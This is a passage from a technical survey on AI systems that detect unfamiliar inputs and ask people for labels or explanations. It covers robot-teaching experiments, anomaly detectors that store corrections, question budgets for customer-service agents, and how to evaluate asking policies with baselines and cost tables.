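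In the second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. After two demonstrations of each skill, Simon asked two scripted questions.

| Type of question | Chosen as smartest | Chosen as easiest | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 3 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 14.1 | 3.3 |
| Demonstration | 2 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 7.4 | 24.1 |
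| Feature | 13 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 9.6 | 7.2 |

Only the ranking for smartness was statistically significant. Feature queries took the least time, about 17 seconds, even though some participants needed the experimenter to repeat them. Demonstration queries took 31 seconds.

Most people answered label and feature queries with a plain yes or no, which sometimes left out a condition. One participant wrote afterwards, "I said yes, but that would only work for a full box of cereal". A robot that stored only the yes would apply it to a half-empty box. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that robots should also be able to interpret answers such as "sometimes".

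The experiment didn't measure how much the robot would have learned from each answer. It also paired each skill with only one type of question, so the ratings of feature queries may partly reflect the task they were paired with, pouring a drink.

Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz (2018), in *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration*, measured learning on a task of sorting groceries into four classes. There were 84 features, most of them irrelevant, such as the angles of the robot's joints. With 12 training images, a classifier was more accurate when people had picked the relevant features than when an algorithm had. With 100 images, the two were about equal. With 12 images, people also did better by naming features than by choosing good examples, the opposite of what Bullard and colleagues had expected. Asking which features mattered worked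 better than asking which ones to ignore.

People can name relevant features only if the features mean something to them. In a follow-up survey, 48 people mostly picked useful features for the game Pacman and for steering a robot through a crowd. They did much worse at picking features for telling fire from smoke in thermal images, where the useful ones included the skewness of pixel intensities.

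### What explanations add beyond labels

Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *ALICE*, measured how many labels an explanation could replace. Their system learned to recognise 25 species of bird from 15 labelled photographs of each. It worked in rounds:

1. It fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each species in the feature space and found the three pairs of species whose distributions were closest.
2. It asked an amateur birdwatcher how to tell each pair apart. For two kinds of gull, the answer was that one has a black ring near the tip of its bill and the other has a red spot.
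3. A simple parser extracted the body part, here the bill, and the system cropped that part from every training photograph of the two species.
4. It merged the pair into one class in the main classifier and trained a small extra classifier, using the crops as well as the whole photographs, to separate them.

After four rounds and 12 explanations, accuracy had risen from 59.5% to 76.1%. An ordinary classifier needed another 375 labelled photographs to reach 75.9%, so each explanation helped about as much as 30 labels. In a second test, where the task was to recognise how two people in a photograph are related, each explanation helped about as much as 13 labels. The explanations in that test came from an existing database, not from a person answering questions.

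Part of the gain on birds came from the new classifiers, not the birdwatcher's explanations. Accuracy was already about 66.5% with the same structure but no crops, so the content of the explanations added roughly 9.5 of the 16.5 points, and the figure of 30 labels overstates their value. The time saved is also uncertain. Liang and colleagues cite studies in which an explanation took about twice as much effort as a label, but their birdwatcher checked a field guide before writing each one. The system also needed the locations of body parts in the training photographs.

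Another way to get more information from each request is to ask people to rank items or select one from a group, as *Beyond Labels* (2026) does. On a task of classifying words by sentiment, this cut the estimated annotation time by more than half compared with asking only for labels. However, a ranking doesn't explain why the person chose that order.

None of these experiments compares explanations with labels in a system that asks because an input is far from its reference set. Such a comparison may exist, but none has come to light. ALICE asked the birdwatcher about species that were close together, which is a sign of ambiguity, and showed no photographs. Its result shows that an explanation can replace many labels when classes are easy to confuse. But with a new kind of input, the system may have no second class to contrast it with and no stored examples to apply the explanation to.

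### Showing the person what is unfamiliar

"I don't recognise this" gives the person little idea what to explain. If the features have names and vary independently, the system can split the novelty score into a contribution from each one. In the pump example, suppose a warm day coincides with high pressure, so that the deviations from the mean are 5 for temperature and 0.5 for pressure. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

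(5 / 10)² + (0.5 / 0.1)² = 0.25 + 25 = 25.25

Pressure accounts for 99% of the novelty, so the system should ask about pressure. Naming the closest known case also helps, as in "This looks most like a vase, but it has a cable. Does the cable matter?"

The dimensions of an image embedding usually have no names, but a system can still show a person which part of an image is unusual. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) uses PatchCore, a detector for factory inspection that divides each image into 784 overlapping patches. PatchCore measures how far each patch is from stored patches of normal products and uses the largest distance as the image's score. The distances also form a map of the image, which can show the person which part raised the score.

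A robot can also use its body when it asks a question. Simon moved the bottle through several angles while asking about its orientation, so it didn't have to describe the angles in words. The human learners in the first experiment pointed, gestured or handled objects in 59% of their feature queries.

A language model could describe the unfamiliar part fluently, but the description should come from the calculation that triggered the request. Otherwise the person may, for example, explain a cable when a shadow raised the novelty score.

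### A robot that names what it is unsure about

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built a robot that tells its teacher which feature to think about. The "explanations" in the paper's subtitle are the robot's messages. The teacher replies with demonstrations, so the study doesn't test what a system can learn from human explanations.

Suppose somebody teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. They keep the cup upright every time, but pass a laptop at distances of 10, 25, 40 and 55 cm. The robot can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter to them or whether they were concentrating on the cup. Merker and colleagues express the problem with a model of how likely a person is to demonstrate a path τ:

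*P*(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

φᵢ(τ) is the total value of feature *i* along the path, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently their demonstrations attend to it. Because θᵢ and βᵢ are multiplied together, a feature that the person doesn't care about produces the same demonstrations as one that they care about but neglected. More demonstrations of the same kind would not separate the two.

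The robot proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates the variance of each feature across the demonstrations. For the laptop distances above, this is 375 cm².
2. It compares each variance with simulated demonstrations in which that feature either mattered or didn't. This step is necessary because a variance in square centimetres can't be compared directly with the variance of an angle.
3. It calculates which set of features the person most likely neglected. A language model first removes features that are probably irrelevant to the task, since each extra feature doubles the number of possible sets.
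4. It fills in a template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.
5. It learns from both batches, but gives them different values of β. In the new demonstrations, β is high for the named features and low for the rest. In the original ones, it is the other way round.

In simulation, the robot began with ten demonstrations in which the teacher ignored one or two of four features, and then received up to five more. It generally recovered the teacher's preferences better than robots that asked about random features. The simulated teachers always attended to whatever the robot named.

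Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, they either received no guidance, watched the arm carry out what it had learned so far, or heard which feature it was unsure about. Everyone already knew the four objectives, and the feature named was always the right one. The study therefore tested the effect of the message but not the robot's ability to identify what it had yet to learn.

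On a scale from 0 to 1, performance rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, and fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the preview. These effects were small, but the advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant. That advantage depended on the different values of β in step 5. Without them, the demonstrations that followed the message also made performance worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used those values, the differences were no longer significant.

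The message is still useful. Once a robot has named the laptop, it has a reason to treat the new demonstrations as evidence about the laptop. Without the message, it would be guessing. Participants said they had emphasised the right feature in 23 of 24 tasks after hearing its name, compared with 15 of 24 after the preview. The message didn't measurably reduce their workload. Five participants preferred it, five preferred the preview and two preferred no guidance. Some liked having a specific path to correct, so a system could both name the feature and show what it would do.

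The robot asks because its teacher's behaviour varied, so it may ask even at a familiar table. It can name only features on its list, so if the person was steering the cup away from a draught, a message about the laptop would not reveal that. Merker and colleagues suggest asking whether a feature matters before collecting demonstrations. The answer would be an explanation, and a "no" would save the person from demonstrating anything.

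### Where to store the answer

Adding the grinder to the reference set is the simplest way to store an answer. This makes similar inputs familiar, but the similarity is in appearance, so the robot would keep the flask out of the dishwasher because it looks like the grinder.

Adding a feature changes the distances themselves. If the robot records a motor as 1 and its absence as 0, the distance between the grinder and the flask rises from 0.2 to

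√(0.2² + 1²) = 1.02

The flask no longer matches the grinder, but the hand blender is still 0.9 away because adding a feature can't bring two inputs closer. To match the blender with the grinder, the robot also has to give appearance less weight. If it multiplies differences in appearance by 0.3, the blender is 0.27 away, which is within the threshold.

The new weights could cause mistakes with other items. The distance between a wooden salad bowl and a steel one falls from 0.9 to 0.27, since neither has a motor, so the robot would put the wooden bowl in the dishwasher without asking. It should therefore use the new weights only when deciding whether something is like the grinder. Similarly, ALICE applies the advice about bills only to the classifier for those two gulls. The robot must also work out which stored items have motors and then recalibrate the threshold, because the old scores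 were all calculated with a different distance measure.

Each rule needs its own record of the condition, the action, the reason, any known exceptions, and the input that prompted it. Before using a rule, the system has to determine whether the condition holds. If a rule applies only to objects with motors and the system can't tell whether an object has one, it should ask rather than guess. It should also ask when two rules recommend different actions for the same input.

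### When another stored example does harm

Abbas and colleagues show that storing correct answers can make a system worse. When PatchCore raised a false alarm, a simulated reviewer labelled the image "normal" and the system added all 784 of the image's patches to memory. The researchers tested this on 15 categories of products and materials. They excluded 30% of the test images from correction and repeated the experiment with 20 different splits.

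On those images, corrections raised the AUROC from 0.826 to 0.972 for toothbrushes and from 0.900 to 0.998 for metal nuts, two categories whose normal appearance the original memory had covered poorly. But for six other categories, including pills, transistors and metal grids, performance stayed flat or fell. Performance in those six categories still rose on the images available for review, partly because the system was comparing corrected images with stored copies of themselves.

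Abbas and colleagues blame patches that duplicated what the memory already covered. Duplicates may do harm because PatchCore scored each patch by its average distance to the nine nearest stored patches. If a patch showing a defect is 1 away from one normal patch and 2 away from the next eight, its score is (1 + 8 × 2) / 9 = 1.89. If the system then stores eight near-copies of the closest patch, the score falls to about 1, and the defect may pass as normal.

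Their remedy is a novelty gate, a second threshold that decides what to store. The system adds a patch only if its distance to the nearest stored patch exceeds a limit. The researchers set this limit at the median of such distances for normal images before any corrections. The table shows the change in AUROC after corrections.

| Category | All patches stored | With the novelty gate |
|---|---|---|
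| Toothbrush | +0.146 | +0.101 |
| Metal nut | +0.098 | +0.089 |
| Pill | −0.023 | +0.007 |
| Transistor | −0.024 | +0.005 |
| Cable | −0.019 | +0.006 |
| Capsule | −0.009 | +0.003 |
| Tile | −0.013 | −0.001 |
| Grid | −0.047 | −0.031 |

The gate removed nearly all the harm in five of the six categories, but it also reduced the gain for toothbrushes. Grids still got worse, so duplicates can't be the only cause there. When the system started with only ten normal images, almost everything it stored was new, so corrections with the gate significantly improved 12 of the 15 categories and significantly harmed none.

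The same idea applies to a robot that asks for explanations. A photograph of the grinder also shows the worktop, which is already familiar to the robot. The robot should store only the patches that show the grinder.

### Wrong and vague explanations

The simulated reviewer was always right. If a real one labelled a defective product "normal", the system could store up to 784 patches from that image. Those would make up about 6.5% of a memory near its limit of 12,000 patches. But a memory built from ten images has only 78 patches, so one mistake could add ten times as many as it already holds. The novelty gate would not prevent this, because patches that show a defect are likely to be novel.

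ALICE suggests that wrong explanations can be worse than none. When Liang and colleagues replaced the body parts the birdwatcher had named with random ones, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 64.4%, slightly below the figure with no crops. In the test on relationships, random objects reduced accuracy to 27.2%, below the 33.7% the system had achieved before any explanations.

A system can check a new rule against cases it has already handled. If somebody glances at the grinder and says "metal doesn't go in the dishwasher", the robot can compare this with the 40 steel pans it has washed without anyone objecting. The contradiction is a good reason to ask a follow-up question. The check is weakest for the most unfamiliar inputs because the robot has few stored cases to compare them with.

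An answer such as "be careful with that" gives the robot no condition to test and no action to take. The robot can ask for what is missing, or propose a specific rule and ask whether it is right. Simon's teachers took only a few seconds to answer a yes-or-no question, so a follow-up may add little to the interruption. The follow-up should still allow "it depends" as an answer, or the robot may miss the condition about the full box of cereal.

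### How far an explanation should apply

People usually explain the case in front of them and leave out the exceptions. Abbas and colleagues found that a system can apply even correct examples too broadly. In one trial, they gave the detector a second memory of confirmed defects and scored each image by whether it was closer to the normal patches or the defective ones. The AUROC fell by 0.226 for pills and 0.299 for screws, because about 28 defective images made a wide range of normal appearances look suspicious.

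A cautious system could apply a rule without asking when an input is close to the one that prompted the rule. If an input meets the rule's condition but looks very different, the system could ask for a yes or no first. The most useful cases to ask about are near the edge of the rule, such as an electric toothbrush that has a motor but is waterproof, whereas asking about another grinder would reveal little.

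Each confirmation adds only a little evidence for a rule. If a person confirms a rule in ten randomly chosen cases without finding an exception, exceptions could still plausibly make up as much as 26% of the cases it covers. It takes 59 confirmations to bring that limit below 5%. A 5% limit may be good enough for a rule about what to keep out of a dishwasher, where an error usually just leaves an object dirty. A rule that permits something irreversible, such as "anything in this folder is safe to delete", should stay narrow for much longer.

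### When a stored input silences later questions

Storing the grinder stops the novelty test from triggering on it again, even if the person's answer was "no idea, ask me later". The system therefore needs separate records of whether it has encountered an input and whether it can handle it. The office robot of Burghouts and colleagues did this simply, by storing "not competent" with the lab room.

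The system can check whether an answer has resolved the question by processing the same input again. If the answer leads to one clear action, the system can treat the question as resolved. If not, it should mark the input as unresolved, and ask again or use a safe fallback the next time a similar input appears.

An explanation may also cover only part of an input. Suppose the grinder has a frayed cable, and the person explains about motors and water but doesn't notice the cable. If the robot stores the whole image as explained, it won't ask about the next frayed cable that looks the same. It should store only the parts the explanation covers and keep treating the cable as unfamiliar.

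Some errors will be found only later, so the system should record which answer each stored entry came from. It can then remove only the entries that came from a bad answer. Deleting whatever lies near an error is much riskier. In an early, single-run test on toothbrushes, Abbas and colleagues deleted the stored patches closest to those that had let a defect through. The AUROC fell from 0.81 to about 0.55 even when they removed just one patch per correction, because the system also relied on those patches to recognize normal toothbrushes.

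## Evaluating a policy for asking

Abbas and colleagues judged each change to their detector by AUROC, which measures how well a novelty score ranks inputs. A system that interrupts people also needs to be tested on whether its questions are worth answering and whether the work gets done.

| Level | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Do novel inputs score higher than familiar ones? | AUROC, misses at a fixed false-alarm rate |
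| Decision to ask | Does the system ask when an answer would prevent an error, and early enough? | Precision, recall, delay |
| Outcome | Are people better off? | Task performance, harm avoided, human effort, later requests saved |

### How a better detector can make a worse policy

Suppose an assistant has to file 1,000 documents. Of these, 900 are familiar, 80 are ordinary invoices in a new layout, and 20 are a new type of contract. Without help, the assistant would misfile the 20 contracts and file the other 980 documents correctly. Finding a misfiled document takes a person 30 minutes. A request takes 2 minutes, and the answer always prevents the error.

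Detector A is sensitive to layout and detector B to wording. The designer sets both thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| New layouts detected, of 80 | 76 | 20 |
| New contracts detected, of 20 | 8 | 18 |
| All novel inputs detected | 84% | 38% |
| False alarms, of 900 | 45 | 45 |
| Requests | 129 | 83 |
| Requests that prevent an error (precision) | 6% | 22% |
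| Errors prevented (recall) | 40% | 90% |
| Minutes spent answering | 258 | 166 |
| Minutes lost to errors | 360 | 60 |
| Total minutes | 618 | 226 |

Detector A finds more than twice as many novel inputs as B, but its policy loses nearly three times as much time, slightly more than the 600 minutes that would be lost by never asking. Precision and recall reveal this problem because they count errors prevented rather than novel inputs found. Ask-F1 combines precision and recall for missing information.

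Those figures treat each request separately, so they leave out the later benefit of an explanation. Suppose the assistant asks about the first contract and gets a six-minute explanation that lets it file the other 19 correctly without asking. With detector B, the total falls from 226 minutes to 136, although the detector hasn't changed. An evaluation that scored only the first request would miss this saving and show the explanation taking three times as long as a label to prevent the same single error.

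Delay should be measured separately. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, a doctoral dissertation posted to arXiv in October 2026, studied it with rain gauges. A gauge blocked by dust reports zero, which is also the correct reading on most days. If the weather service waits for more evidence, it sends fewer technicians to working gauges but loses more data from blocked ones. Tematelewo therefore plotted the delay before the first alarm against the false-alarm rate, while holding the share of missed faults fixed. For a system that asks, it is often more useful to measure delay by the number of actions the system takes between meeting something new and asking about it, because wrong actions such as deletions can do more harm than time spent thinking.

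### Comparing policies at equal request rates

A policy that asks more often usually performs better because people do more of the work. To compare two policies, an evaluator should vary each policy's threshold, plot performance against request rate, and compare the curves at the same rate. If some questions take much longer to answer than others, minutes of human time are a better horizontal axis than request rate.

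Three simple policies help to interpret the curves:

- Never asking shows what the system can do alone.
- Always asking shows what it can do with all the help it could get. If it still fails, the fault may lie in the answers or in how it uses them.
- Asking at random, at the same rate as the policy under test, shows whether the choice of inputs matters.

In the filing example, asking about 129 documents chosen at random would cover 2.6 of the 20 contracts on average and lose 781 minutes. Detector A's policy loses 163 fewer minutes, so it selects documents better than chance. It also loses less time than always asking, which would take 2,000 minutes. Only the comparison with never asking, which loses even less time, shows that the policy isn't worth using.

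In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem. They compared methods for deciding when a model should withhold a prediction because it can't explain it well, so the explanations were the model's own and not a person's. The researchers trained each method on 40% of the data, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the remaining 50%, comparing the methods at equal rejection rates from 1% to 25%. They repeated this ten times with different splits. On three of the five datasets, distance to the nearest training inputs identified poor explanations with an AUROC of 0.61, 0.54 and 0.63, while a method trained on judgments of explanation quality reached 0.67, 0.77 and 0.94. A score that detects novel inputs well may therefore still be poor at finding the inputs that matter for a particular purpose.

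Two policies rarely ask at the same rate, but an evaluator can match their rates by mixing two settings of one policy. Suppose policy X asks 1.8 questions per task, and a simpler policy asks 1.2 at one setting and 2.2 at another. Using the second setting on a random 60% of tasks and the first on the rest gives an average of 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.8 questions per task. If the two settings score 45 and 50 points, the mixture scores 48, so X must score more than 48 to outperform the simpler policy at that rate.

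When a system learns from answers, the evaluator also has to test it on inputs that nobody has explained to it. Otherwise a system that has only memorised the answers will seem to have learned. This happened when corrected factory images matched stored copies of themselves.

### Novel-SS: animals the camera hasn't seen

Tematelewo built a benchmark, Novel-SS, that tests a system on detecting novelty, asking about it, and then learning from the answers. It contains 163,560 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park. The system has to report which species are present, how many animals of each, and what they are doing.

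Familiar images show one of ten known species, by day, with all the animals either standing or moving. There are five types of novelty:

- a new species, such as a baboon or a cheetah
- two or more known species together
- a new activity, either eating or resting
- standing and moving animals of one species in the same image
- a new environment: night, dawn or dusk, fog, or snow (software added the fog and snow)

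The benchmark has four phases. Before deployment, the system trains on familiar images and gets a small validation set with a few examples of novelty. It then processes 500 familiar images. An unknown share of the next 1,500 images are novel, and nobody tells the system when this phase begins. These images arrive in batches of ten. After making its predictions for a batch, the system may request annotations for some of the images. The experiments allowed five per batch, or 750 in all. Finally, the system processes 1,000 test images, some familiar and some novel, without any feedback. The benchmark includes one such trial for each of the first four types of novelty, one for each of the four environments, and one with no novelty.

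Each annotation only labels the species, counts and activities in one image, so Novel-SS doesn't test what a system could learn from an explanation, such as how to tell two kinds of antelope apart.

Tematelewo's own system, DCA-SS (detect, characterize, accommodate), computes its novelty score from several signals. Some measure how weakly an image matches every known species or activity, and another measures how unusual the whole image looks. A small classifier, trained partly on the validation examples of novelty, combines these signals into a probability that the image is novel.

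DCA-SS uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the latest 40 scores with the first 300, and raises an alarm if they differ enough. Tematelewo set the cut-off by simulating 1,000 trials without novelty and choosing the value at which 10% of them raised an alarm. After an alarm, DCA-SS requests labels for the five highest-scoring images in every batch until the phase ends, then retrains once on all the answers. The threshold therefore determines when the system starts asking, and the budget determines how often it asks after that.

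The next table compares DCA-SS with the same network when it neither asks nor adapts. F1 combines precision and recall in recognising species, and the figures are for novel images in the final phase.

| What was new | AUROC of the novelty score | Requests | F1 without asking | F1 with DCA-SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.83 | 720 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Combination of species | 0.96 | 735 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
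| Dawn or dusk | 0.84 | 735 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Night | 1.00 | 740 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Snow | 0.74 | 735 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 745 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The detector was perfect at night, but 740 labels raised F1 by only 0.03. For new species, 720 labels raised it by 0.02. Tematelewo attributes the poor results on new species and activities to a total failure to learn the rare ones. Better detection would not fix that. The only large gain was for combinations of species, where the average error in counting animals in novel images also fell, from 7.64 to 2.45. On familiar images in the same trial, the counting error rose from 0.28 to 0.44.

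The number of requests also shows how late the alarm came. A system that asked from the first batch would make 750 requests, so 720 means that the alarm came about 60 images after novelty began. In fog, it came after about ten images. That is surprisingly quick for a score that barely separated foggy images from clear ones, so it may be partly due to chance.

The alarm failed in two trials. One of them contained no novelty, but the alarm went off anyway and DCA-SS requested 570 labels. This is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 10%, but a single trial can't confirm the rate. The false alarm wasted those labels and also made the system worse at recognising activities on familiar images. Its F1 on that task was 0.88 after retraining, compared with 0.95 for the system that never asked.

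In the trial with animals of one species both standing and moving, DCA-SS made no requests. Tematelewo reports an AUROC of 0.00 for this trial, which would mean that every novel image scored lower than every familiar one. The test should have detected so large a change, so the figure may only reflect the absence of an alarm. Supplying perfect detection raised F1 for activities on the novel images from 0.70 to 0.74 but required 750 labels. Tematelewo suggests using a few requests to check whether an alarm is real, which could prevent both kinds of failure.

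These results show that asking helped less than the detector's accuracy would suggest, but not whether the images chosen by novelty score were useful. Testing this would require a comparison with five random images from each batch.

### Ask Less, Ask Better: setting a budget for questions

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, October 2026) concentrates on the human side of the comparison. Its agents ask when a language model judges that it needs something from the user, not when a novelty threshold is crossed, and the answers are preferences, facts and approvals rather than explanations. Its method of comparing policies would also work for requests triggered by novelty.

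The agents handled 382 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel, telecoms and online shopping. GPT-5.5 played the customer and revealed details only when asked. Each agent had a limit of one, two or three optional questions per task, after which the system refused further questions and the agent had to proceed. Logins and confirmations that the company's rules required didn't count toward the limit. Each message counted as one question, however many things the agent asked about in it, and agents asked about two things per message on average.

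Because a count treats all questions alike, Zhang and colleagues also defined a user-attention cost. For the questions *q* in a task, it is

*A* = Σ [1 + (1 − *r*(*q*) / 20) + (1 − *v*(*q*) / 10)]

where *r* is how easy the question is to read, from 0 to 20, and *v* is how valuable it is, from 0 to 10. Each question therefore costs between 1 and 3 units. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigns both scores without seeing the reply or the result of the task. It gives a high value only if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent couldn't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it.

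A clear question about the size a shopper wants might score 18 for readability and 9 for value, giving a cost of 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 units. A muddled question about a price shown on the product page might score 10 for readability and 1 for value, giving a cost of 1 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4 units.

The table gives averages over the four task types and eight models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4.6, Grok 4.3, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B. Reward is the task score out of 100.

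| Questions allowed | Reward | Attention cost saved | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 100% | 72% | 0% |
| 1 | 42.3 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 45.4 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 46.6 | 36% | 94% | 80% |
| No limit | 49.4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues report that an agent allowed one question keeps 86% of the reward it would earn with unlimited asking, while an agent that never asks keeps 72%. Unlimited asking adds 14 points over never asking, and a single question keeps about half of that gain. Without the never-ask baseline, the 86% figure would overstate the benefit of asking one question.

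The right budget depends on how much users mind being asked. The questions an agent asked beyond a budget of three added about 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention, roughly half the average for all its questions. A user who would give up more than two points of reward to avoid one unit of attention is therefore better off with that budget. The savings also depend on what counts as an interruption. When Zhang and colleagues counted one unit of attention for each required login or confirmation, the savings for budgets of one, two and three fell to 38%, 27% and 17%.

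Models differed greatly in how well they asked. On the telecoms tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points over never asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9 points. Request rate alone would therefore be a misleading measure of how well a model asks.

Other ways of restraining the agents did less well. Telling them to ask sparingly reduced attention cost by only 16%. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the value-of-information method of Dong and colleagues. Their version had a slightly higher attention cost than unlimited asking and earned 2 points less. In a follow-up with three GPT models, they combined it with a question budget. Agents using both asked as many questions as agents with the budget alone, but their questions scored 8.8 points lower for value on a 100-point scale, and they earned 4.6 points less reward at equal attention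 cost.

This is weak evidence against value of information in general, because the adapted version measured how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty about what the user wanted, not how much it would improve the outcome of the task. Its estimates of value did not correlate with the judge's. Zhang and colleagues note that they did not test the original method in its original setting.

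They also built an agent that reviews each question before sending it, using a record of everything the user has said. Under the same budget, this agent reduced the demand on users' attention by a further 13% and lost 0.8 points of reward, about what one would expect from asking less. Its questions were more valuable on average. On the shopping tasks, however, it learned 2.9 percentage points fewer of the shoppers' hidden requirements than an agent with only a budget that asked the same number of questions. Even agents with unlimited questions learned only 31% of these requirements.

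The review rule was at fault because it treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. With a stricter rule for blocking questions, three GPT models scored 5.2 points higher. An average over the questions an agent asks leaves out the ones it should have asked but didn't, so an evaluator needs to measure recall as well.

To test whether the attention cost matches human judgment, two professional annotators read 120 pairs of conversations and chose the more tiring one in each pair. In half the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators chose the conversation with the higher attention cost 75% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 65% to 85%. The value score alone agreed with them 74% of the time and readability alone 57%, so most of the agreement came from whether the questions were worth asking. But all the equal-count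 pairs differed clearly in attention cost, which makes agreement easier, and the annotators were reading the conversations, not being interrupted themselves.

### What simulated users leave out

Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the customer in their experiments, and its answers did not become less patient as the questions continued. Simulated users let researchers run thousands of tasks and repeat them exactly, but they leave out several of the ways that questions burden a real person.

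Simulated users are easier for an agent to work with than people are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. People sent short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and simulated users tended to provide more details at once. An agent that rarely needs to ask in simulation may therefore need to ask much more with people. Instructing one model to behave more like a person made some features more lifelike but reduced its overall resemblance to people.

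The outcome measure can be wrong too. When the automatic check recorded a failure, the human customers judged the task successful 71% of the time. When it recorded a success, they judged a third of the tasks unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

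An evaluation should also include a variety of people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded in 51% of tasks with US speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing with a single simulated customer would miss that gap. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67% to 76%, a difference as large as many of those between asking policies.

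Simulated users rarely give wrong answers. The developers of *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, checked 312 replies from its simulated user by hand and found only 4 incorrect. This accuracy is convenient for testing whether an agent asks, but it leaves untested what happens when somebody gives a hurried or mistaken explanation and the system applies it to fifty later cases.

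An evaluator also cannot assume that a check on the simulated user will find its faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users, such as stopping early or approving broken work. Three existing sets of checks found only five or six of the ten. Their combined scores even favoured users told to approve broken work, and a user like that would make nearly every question look unnecessary. A new set of checks found all ten, but its designers already knew which faults to look for.

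An evaluator can include some human unreliability in a simulation. In the filing example, suppose the person ignores some requests and answers others wrongly, so that each of the 18 useful requests with detector B prevents an error only with probability *r*. The 83 requests still take 166 minutes, so asking beats never asking only if 18 × 30 × *r* is more than 166, which requires *r* to be above about 31%. With detector A, asking loses time even when every answer is right. Running the simulation at several values of *r* shows how unreliable people can be before a policy stops saving time. Measuring *r* itself, and whether it falls as requests accumulate, requires tests with real people.

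A field study should therefore record more than the number of questions:

| What to record | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| The novelty score of every input, the threshold, and the nearest stored input | What another threshold would have done |
| The action the system would have taken without an answer | Whether the request prevented an error |
| When each request appeared, and when the person opened and answered it | Delay and silence |
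| How many requests the person had already had that day | Fatigue |
| The exact answer and any later correction | Wrong and incomplete explanations |
| Every later input to which the system applied the answer, with the result | Requests saved, and errors that a bad explanation spread |
| What the person was doing before, and how long they took to return to it | Interruption cost beyond the time spent answering |

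Response times can suggest fatigue but don't prove it, since people also get faster with practice. Repeating a few settled questions at different times of day is a better test, because the evaluator already knows the right answers. A short survey can collect information that logs don't record. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked people about the number of questions, the effort of answering them, and whether they would use the agent again.

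### Inputs that nobody judged

People usually judge only the inputs that triggered a request, so field records systematically leave out errors on other inputs. The log for detector B shows 18 errors prevented and none missed, so its recall appears to be 100% when it is really 90%. The log for detector A also shows a recall of 100%, but the detector's true recall is 40%.

An evaluator can use old records to test a higher threshold but not a lower one, because the records contain answers only for inputs the system asked about. If the system has been asking above a score of 3, the log contains answers for every input above 3, so the evaluator can work out which problems among them a threshold of 4 would have caught and missed. Inputs between 2 and 3 have scores but no answers, so the evaluator can't tell how many of them the system handled correctly or what a threshold of 2 would have caught.

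Complaints reveal some of the errors on inputs the system didn't flag, but mostly the ones that people easily notice. Somebody will report a missing contract before an audit but may never report a slightly wrong date. Randomly checking unflagged inputs gives an unbiased estimate of how often errors occur among them, but it is slow.

When the system asks for an explanation, nobody sees what would have happened without it. For a single decision, the system can record the action it would have taken, but it should not show that action to the person before they answer, since a tired person may simply agree. On a longer task, one answer can change everything that follows, so evaluators need to compare complete runs with and without help. If errors are minor and reversible, the designer can let the system act without asking on a random 5% of the inputs it would normally ask about. Otherwise, the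 designer should make the comparison in a simulation.

### A protocol

The following steps suit a system that asks for explanations when an input is far from its reference set.

1. **Choose the main outcome in advance.** Decide how many minutes an error is worth and which errors are too serious to trade against time. Report those separately. A policy that saves ten hours and deletes a patient's records has not saved ten hours.
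2. **Split the data by source, not by item.** Keep the reference set, the calibration set, the inputs used for tuning, the stream on which the system may ask, and the final test separate. Frames from one video or pages from one document belong in the same part. The final test needs familiar inputs, new examples of things that people explained, and types of novelty that appeared in no earlier part. These measure, respectively, whether learning did damage, whether explanations carried over, and whether the detector still works on surprises.
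3. **Run the baselines.** Include never asking, always asking, random asking at the same rate, and at least one signal other than distance, such as confidence. To find out what explanations add, use the same threshold twice, once requesting labels and once requesting explanations, and give both versions the same total human time.
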